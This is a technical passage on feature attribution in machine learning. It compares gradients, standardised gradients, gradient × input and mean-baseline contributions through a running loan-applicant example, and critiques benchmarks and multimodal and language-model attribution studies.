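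Saifullah and colleagues sum the scores within each word or image patch, then scale the sum down in proportion to the group's size, which amounts to using the mean. A one-token word has 768 embedding values, and a 16 × 16 pixel patch with three colour channels also has 768 values, so both keep their full sum. A word that the model splits into three tokens has its sum divided by three.

One way to compare types of input is to count how many of the top 10% of scores belong to each. When LayoutLMv3 sorted scanned documents into 16 classes, raw attention, which uses the network's internal weights, put up to 80% of the top scores in the image. Integrated gradients favoured the text. Occlusion, which hides one piece of the input at a time and records the change in output, favoured the image but gave text and layout a moderate share. On receipts and forms, where the task was to label individual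 words, integrated gradients and occlusion both gave the image little importance.

Occlusion was the most faithful of the 13 methods overall in their tests, which is some evidence that the image matters more for sorting documents. But most of those tests favour occlusion because they also hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

Text can also score higher than images. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. When one model correctly counted two dogs, the ten inputs scored highest by two existing methods included option letters and punctuation but no image patches. With VTRACE, the method Yuan and colleagues developed, seven of the top ten were image patches.

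VTRACE rescales the image scores so that their total, relative to the text, matches a separate measurement. It hides the whole image, the whole question, or both, and records how far the log-probability of the model's answer falls. If D is the fall in each case, the image's share of the effect is based on

½ · (D_image + D_both − D_text)

which is a Shapley value with two players. For example, if hiding the image costs 2, hiding the text costs 5 and hiding both costs 6, the image gets 1.5 and the text 4.5. The image scores should then make up a quarter of the total. The order of the patches within the image stays the same.

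Yuan and colleagues checked the rankings by restoring hidden inputs from the highest score down and measuring how quickly the answer's probability recovered. Across six sets of questions, rescaling raised the average recovery score slightly, from 0.602 to 0.610. It also slightly improved the result of the reverse test, which removes the highest-scoring inputs first, from 0.200 to 0.187 (lower is better). VTRACE also traces influence through the model's intermediate reasoning, and leaving that out lowered the recovery score much further, to 0.470, so a difference in scale explains only part of why images rank too low.

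The two-player formula divides the joint effect of image and text equally between them. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) instead gives separate scores to the image, the text and their interaction. In the example above, compared with hiding both, the image alone adds 1, the text alone adds 4, and their interaction adds another 1. The paper also replaces the image and text with generated alternatives that change the decision, rather than with blanks. This keeps the comparison closer to real inputs, but the scores then depend on which alternatives the generator produces.

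Some studies directly compare summed attributions across input types. *PiCME* (2025) sums integrated gradients over the embeddings of different kinds of hospital record, for models that predict in-hospital deaths and patients' conditions. Discharge notes scored highest, and time series of measurements scored much lower. The models that used discharge notes were also the most accurate, which supports the ranking without relying on attribution scores.

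Scaling the scores for each input type separately makes such a comparison impossible. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) min–max scales the absolute scores separately for brain scans and other personal data. The highest score of each type is therefore 1, even if that type hardly affects the prediction. The paper also averages the scaled scores from the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which mixes slopes with contributions. It cautions that its totals for brain regions are not comparable effect sizes across models.

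## Comparing the two corrections

Averaging a gradient with a contribution is hard to interpret, because the two scores measure the effects of different changes in the input. For the loan applicant, the scores computed so far are:

| Score | Presumed change | Income | Age | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | One unit: 1 dollar, 1 year, 0 to 1 | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Standardised gradient | One standard deviation: 20,000 dollars, 15 years, 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
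| Gradient × input | Removal to zero: 52,000 dollars, 30 years, 1 | 2.08 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Contribution from the mean | Move from the mean: +2,000 dollars, −15 years, +0.4 | 0.08 | −0.75 | 0.40 |

A short calculation links the standardised gradient to the contribution from the mean. If βᵢ is the slope for feature i in a linear model, then

βᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ) = βᵢσᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

so the contribution is the standardised gradient times the applicant's z-score. The applicant's z-scores are 0.1 for income, −1 for age and 0.82 for homeownership. Income has the largest standardised gradient but the smallest contribution, because this applicant's income is only a tenth of a standard deviation above average.

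### Proportional changes

Gradient × input also measures the effect of a proportional change. If the applicant's income rises by 1%, or 520 dollars, the log-odds rise by 0.0208, which is one hundredth of the gradient × input score. Ranking features by gradient × input therefore ranks them by how much the log-odds would change if each feature changed by the same percentage.

Economists use a closely related quantity called elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in an input:

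Eᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ / f(x)

Elasticity is gradient × input divided by the prediction. The divisor is the same for every feature, so the order by size doesn't change. The applicant's elasticities are 0.45 for income, 0.33 for age and 0.22 for homeownership. A percentage of log-odds means little, since log-odds of zero are even odds, but this doesn't affect the comparison between features.

For a curved model, gradient × input can still measure how the output responds to a small proportional change in an input, even when it misstates that input's contribution. In the earlier example, f = x² at x = 3, the score was twice the output. The elasticity is therefore 2, so a 1% rise in x raises x² by about 2%.

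Proportional changes still depend on where zero is. A 1% change in a temperature of 20 °C is 0.2 degrees, but it is 2.9 degrees if the same temperature is recorded in kelvins. For someone who doesn't own a home, the homeowner flag is zero, and a proportional change leaves it at zero.

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a measure that makes the analyst state the changes. They designed it for probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates the risk of accidents in systems such as nuclear plants. Their differential importance measure is

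Dᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ) / (∂f/∂x₁ · dx₁ + … + ∂f/∂x_d · dx_d)

where dxᵢ is the small change that the analyst assumes for input i. The measure gives each input's share of the total change in the output. Under uniform changes, every dxᵢ is the same number and cancels, so the shares are proportional to the raw slopes. Under proportional changes, every dxᵢ is the same fraction of xᵢ, so the shares are proportional to gradient × input. Other choices are possible, such as one standard deviation each:

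| Assumed change | Income | Age | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with income in dollars | 0.004% | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Proportional | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Proportional to the standard deviation | 39% | 37% | 24% |

Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues apply the measure to their example of failure times, now with two parts. The slopes of the average time to failure are 0.521 and 0.106 for the two scale parameters, and 0.028 and 0.096 for the two shape parameters. Under proportional changes, the shares are 57% and 23% for scale and 4% and 16% for shape. Because shares add up, the first part accounts for 61% and the second for 39%. (They describe a system that works until both parts have failed, but their numbers fit one that stops at the first failure.)

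Borgonovo, Gatti and Peccati, in *What Drives Value Creation in Investment Projects?*, used proportional changes to study a spreadsheet that a bank and a developer had built to finance a car park. Its 428 inputs included an inflation index, which has no units, and costs in euros, so changing them all by the same amount would have made no sense. The measure was zero for 68 inputs, which the analysts discovered no longer fed into the calculations. The cost of capital ranked 6th for the project's value to shareholders but 368th for the project's ability to repay its debt, because the formula for debt repayment doesn't contain it.

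Equal percentage changes are comparable, but they aren't always equally plausible. A 10% increase takes an inflation rate from 2% to 2.2%, which is common, whereas a 10% increase in the number of parking spaces requires building work.

Shares also become hard to read when the changes offset each other. If the applicant's features move from their means to their actual values, the total change is −0.27. Age then gets a share of 278%, income −30% and homeownership −148%.

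### Where the corrections part

Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature, years at the current address, with a slope of 0.02 per year, a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 5. The standardised gradient and the contribution from the mean can then differ in several ways:

| Case | Standardised gradient | Contribution from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steep slope, typical value: income of 50,000 dollars | 0.80 | 0 |
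| Shallow slope, extreme value: 41 years at the same address | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Saturated feature: income of 90,000 dollars, with no effect above 60,000 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Opposite signs: age of 30 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The first row is the earlier case of a feature at its baseline value, which contributes nothing however steep its slope.

Someone who has lived at the same address for 41 years is 35 years, or seven standard deviations, above the mean. One more year barely changes the model's output, but the 35 years together have a larger effect. The standardised gradient understates that effect because it multiplies the gradient by only one standard deviation.

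Both attributions for the saturated income are correct. The zero means that a small raise wouldn't help, and the 0.40 from integrated gradients means that earning more than average did help.

The positive sign for age describes influence, meaning that the log-odds rise with age. The negative sign describes contribution, meaning that being younger than average lowered this applicant's log-odds. The −0.75 therefore doesn't mean that older people get lower log-odds. For someone aged 60, both scores would be +0.75. Gradient × input in the original units hides the difference between influence and contribution because ages and incomes are positive, so its sign always matches that of the slope.

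### Averaging contributions over people

The two corrections can give the same ranking for a whole population. As *φ-Table* (2025) notes, analysts commonly turn individual Shapley values into a general ranking by averaging their absolute values. In a linear model with the mean as the baseline, this average for one feature is

average of |β(x − μ)| = |β| · average of |x − μ|

If the feature is normally distributed, x − μ equals σz, where z has a standard normal distribution. The average of |z| is

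2 · ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

because the integral of z · e^(−z²/2) from zero to infinity is 1. The average absolute contribution is therefore |β|σ√(2/π), or about 0.80 times the size of the standardised gradient. The factor is the same for every normally distributed feature, so the rankings agree. If income and age are normally distributed, their averages in the loan model are 0.64 and 0.60.

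This depends on using the mean as the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the average contributions are 2.00 for income, 2.25 for age and 0.60 for homeownership, so age ranks first. Taking absolute values before averaging also matters, because in a linear model the signed contributions relative to the mean sum to zero across the data, whatever the slope.

The factor of 0.80 also depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 0.87 for a feature spread evenly over a range and 1 for an evenly split flag. An evenly split flag with a standardised gradient of 0.70 would also have an average absolute contribution of 0.70, which would rank it above age by contribution even though age has the larger standardised gradient, 0.75. For a flag that only 1% of people have, such as the earlier bankruptcy flag, the factor is 0.20. That flag lowers the log-odds by 4, so its standardised gradient is about 0.40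 in size, but its average absolute contribution is only 0.08.

Averaging the squares avoids this problem. In a linear model, the average of β²(x − μ)² is β²σ² for any distribution, so its square root equals the size of the standardised gradient.

Either average may fail to recover the ranking in a nonlinear model, because the slope at a person's own value can differ from the average slope between that value and the mean. For example, in the model f = z² + 1.3w, where z and w are independent and standard normal, the average absolute slope is 1.60 for z and 1.30 for w. But the average absolute contribution is 1.00 for z and 1.04 for w, so the ranking reverses.

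### Koenen and Wright's experiments

Trained networks often have curved responses, so a comparison needs experiments as well as algebra. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Koenen and Wright argue that such disagreement comes mainly from different baselines, and tested this with artificial data of the form

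y = β₀ + β₁ · g(x₁) + … + β₁₂ · g(x₁₂) + noise

For numeric features, g was a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps. Categorical features had 4 or 12 levels, with effects spaced evenly between −1 and 1. All 12 features in a dataset had equally strong effects.

The preprocessing experiment used networks trained on numeric features without scaling, after z-scoring, and after dividing by the largest absolute value. It used four encodings for categories: one-hot columns, one-hot columns with one dropped (dummy encoding), a number for each category (label encoding), and that number in binary, with one column per digit.

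When a categorical feature took up several columns, its scores were added up. For each feature, the scores for 1,000 test cases were then correlated with the true effects β · g(x). Every setting was repeated 200 times.

Plain gradients failed this test for every type of effect, and their correlations were negative for some categorical features. Gradient × input did almost as well as the best methods when effects were linear, but got worse and less stable as effects became more complex. Methods with a zero baseline, including integrated gradients from zero, performed worst when features were unscaled or divided by their largest absolute value, since neither puts the average at zero. Label encoding caused the same problem. Using the mean as the baseline for integrated gradients fixed this and brought its results close to those of methods that average over many baselines.

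Differences in how well the networks fitted the data can't explain much of the effect of scaling. The networks explained 91% to 92% of the variance for linear effects and 57% to 60% for effects with jumps, whichever scaling they used. The encodings are harder to compare, because with 12 levels the networks explained 48% of the variance after one-hot encoding but only 37% after label encoding.

A second experiment varied the strength of the effects: four features had weak effects, four medium and four strong. Numeric features were z-scored. Methods with a mean baseline or many baselines followed the true effects in every setting, and those with many baselines tended to do best on weak and medium effects. For yes-or-no features, plain gradients had strongly negative correlations with the true effects. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave oddly around and between 0 and 1.

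Their last experiment was the one described earlier, in which ten of the 20 features are relevant. For each test case, they took the ten features with the largest absolute scores and computed the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are chosen. Because ten features are chosen and ten are relevant, the two shares are equal, and guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5.

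Over 500 repetitions, plain gradients gave near-perfect results for linear effects, including those of categorical features, even with little training data. They also did very well on nonlinear effects, although a version of DeepSHAP, the best method with many baselines, did better when there was plenty of data. Methods that used the mean as their only baseline did clearly worse, partly because a feature's contribution vanishes when its value is near the mean. About 8% of normally distributed values lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean, so with ten relevant features this affects many test cases.

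### What these tests can detect

Multiplying one set of numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves its correlation with another set unchanged. Multiplying all the scores for one feature by a million would make that feature rank first for almost everyone, but its correlation with the true effects would stay the same. The preprocessing experiment therefore can't detect unit errors between features. It also can't distinguish βx from β(x − μ), which is why the baseline hardly mattered for linear effects. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their comparison ignores such shifts and rescalings, and that these can change rankings.

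The scoring rule also guarantees that plain gradients do badly on linear effects, even if the network has learned the function exactly. The correct slope is the same for everyone, while the effect varies from person to person, and a constant can't correlate with anything. A trained network's slopes vary slightly because its fit is imperfect, so the measured correlations reflect only these imperfections.

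The importance experiment does compare features with one another, but all its numeric features had variances between 0.9 and 1.1, so a slope per unit was almost the same as a slope per standard deviation. With income in dollars, a relevant income feature with a slope of 0.00004 could have ranked below an irrelevant flag with a slope of 0.001, because trained networks rarely give an irrelevant feature a slope of exactly zero.

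The features were also independent, and their effects were additive. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value therefore give the same attributions for the true function when they use the same baseline, so the experiments can't show which method handles interactions better.

Another difficulty is that the true effects describe the data, whereas an attribution should describe the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) criticise several earlier tabular benchmarks for ignoring this difference in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They instead remove parts of artificial inputs and use the change in the trained model's output as the correct answer.

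In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build networks by hand, so they know exactly what each one computes. One test imitates a medical model in which a heart rate of zero matters to the prediction, so an attribution method should give heart rate a nonzero score. That expectation rules out zero as the baseline, so even for a network built by hand, the correct score depends on which baseline someone chooses.

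### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares the scores of different features for the same case, which Koenen and Wright's correlations don't do. Its benchmark has three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 cases, three classes and 20 standardised features, of which only five or six matter. One task has linear class scores, another has nonlinear scores and the third has many interactions.

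The paper also proposes a new method, which adjusts each case's gradient using gradients from the training data. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, written as a column, the method first averages the products of slopes over the training cases:

M = average of g · gᵀ

It keeps only the main directions in M, those whose eigenvalue is more than 1% of the largest, and calls the result M_K. The score for feature j is then

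eⱼ = (xⱼ − meanⱼ) · (M_K · g)ⱼ

The first factor is the individual's distance from the mean, as in a contribution. The second factor gives more weight to directions in which the model is sensitive across the population.

Katakam takes the absolute values of each method's scores and divides them by their sum, so that they add up to 1. For the loan applicant, this would turn contributions of 0.08, −0.75 and 0.40 into 0.07, 0.61 and 0.33. The new scores still show that age mattered most, but not whether it helped or hurt, or by how many log-odds.

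The table shows the average rank correlation with the benchmark's correct scores and, in brackets, the share of the total score that went to irrelevant features:

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (0.066) | 0.516 (0.244) | 0.534 (0.402) |
| SHAP | 0.642 (0.160) | 0.511 (0.409) | 0.466 (0.496) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 (0.245) | 0.403 (0.453) | 0.432 (0.526) |
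| Gradient × input | 0.521 (0.299) | 0.400 (0.461) | 0.431 (0.536) |
| LIME | 0.696 (0.172) | 0.358 (0.619) | 0.230 (0.629) |

These are averages over four runs, each with new data and a new network, and include only correctly classified cases. AGOP-IxG ranks first in every column and takes at most 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with about 33 seconds for SHAP.

The rank correlations look lower than they should because 15 features in the linear task are irrelevant and tie for last place in the correct ranking. A method that orders the other five perfectly but gives these 15 tiny, unequal scores can reach a correlation of only about 0.76 with the usual treatment of ties. AGOP-IxG's 0.707 is close to that limit.

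The correct scores have a more serious problem. A case's class depends only on which of its three class scores is highest. If a feature has a weight of 1.5 in all three, it never affects the class, and a network can classify every case correctly without using it. The benchmark would still count the feature as important, because the correct scores use the weights for only one class. A method can therefore get a lower score for describing the network accurately.

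The nonlinear and interaction tasks use gradient × input, computed from the true function, as the correct scores. One class score in the nonlinear task is sin(x₀) + x₁². At x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 0.8, with a baseline of zero, the actual contributions are 0.84 and 0.64. Gradient × input gives 0.54 and 1.28, which reverses their order, so a method that ranked the contributions correctly would be marked wrong.

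The benchmark doesn't settle the choice between the two corrections either. It doesn't include the plain gradient. Katakam also standardised the features in advance, so unit errors can't appear and gradient × input measures each feature from its mean.

AGOP-IxG itself needs that standardisation. If M is diagonal, recording a feature in a unit ten times larger makes its slope 10 times as large, its entry in M 100 times as large, and its distance from the mean a tenth as large. The feature's score therefore becomes 100 times as large, provided the method keeps the same directions. Unlike gradient × (input − mean), AGOP-IxG doesn't satisfy affine scale invariance.

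Katakam also tested general rankings on two real datasets, covering incomes and credit card defaults. Katakam averaged each method's normalised scores over people, replaced the top-ranked features with their means, and retrained the network. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The area ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the credit data. Averaging over people may have removed much of the difference between methods, as it does in a linear model. The test may also be insensitive, because the retrained network can use correlated features in place of the ones removed. On the income data, accuracy even rose slightly after the first removals for four of the five methods.

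### Weights and contributions inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) do include plain slopes in their comparison, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, although their features aren't columns of a table. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as thousands of features, most of them zero at any moment. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

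To test the scores, they increased 116 features one at a time, each by a step proportional to its typical activity. They recorded how far this shifted the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word, and correlated the shifts with two kinds of score:

| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
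| Average contribution from the mean | 0.256 | −0.054 |

Only the values 0.256 and 0.410 differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests. The weights predicted direction, as slopes should when the test raises each feature. The contributions predicted size better than the weights did.

How Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the contributions probably explains much of this. They kept the signs, so the contributions of different sentences almost cancelled. The baseline was the mean of 100 sentences and the average covered 2,000 others, so each averaged contribution was the weight times the chance difference between the two sample means, typically about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. The sign of that difference is random, which would remove any information about direction. But its size tends to grow with the feature's standard deviation, so the size of the average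 is a noisy version of the standardised gradient. Averaging absolute contributions would have given a cleaner measure of size, and the weights already give the direction.

They also edited sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features that had changed. After they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time by contribution and 61% by weight. After they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figures were 52% and 50%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also play a part. About 87% of the feature values are zero, so most means are probably close to zero, and a feature that a deletion switches off ends up near its baseline and contributes little.
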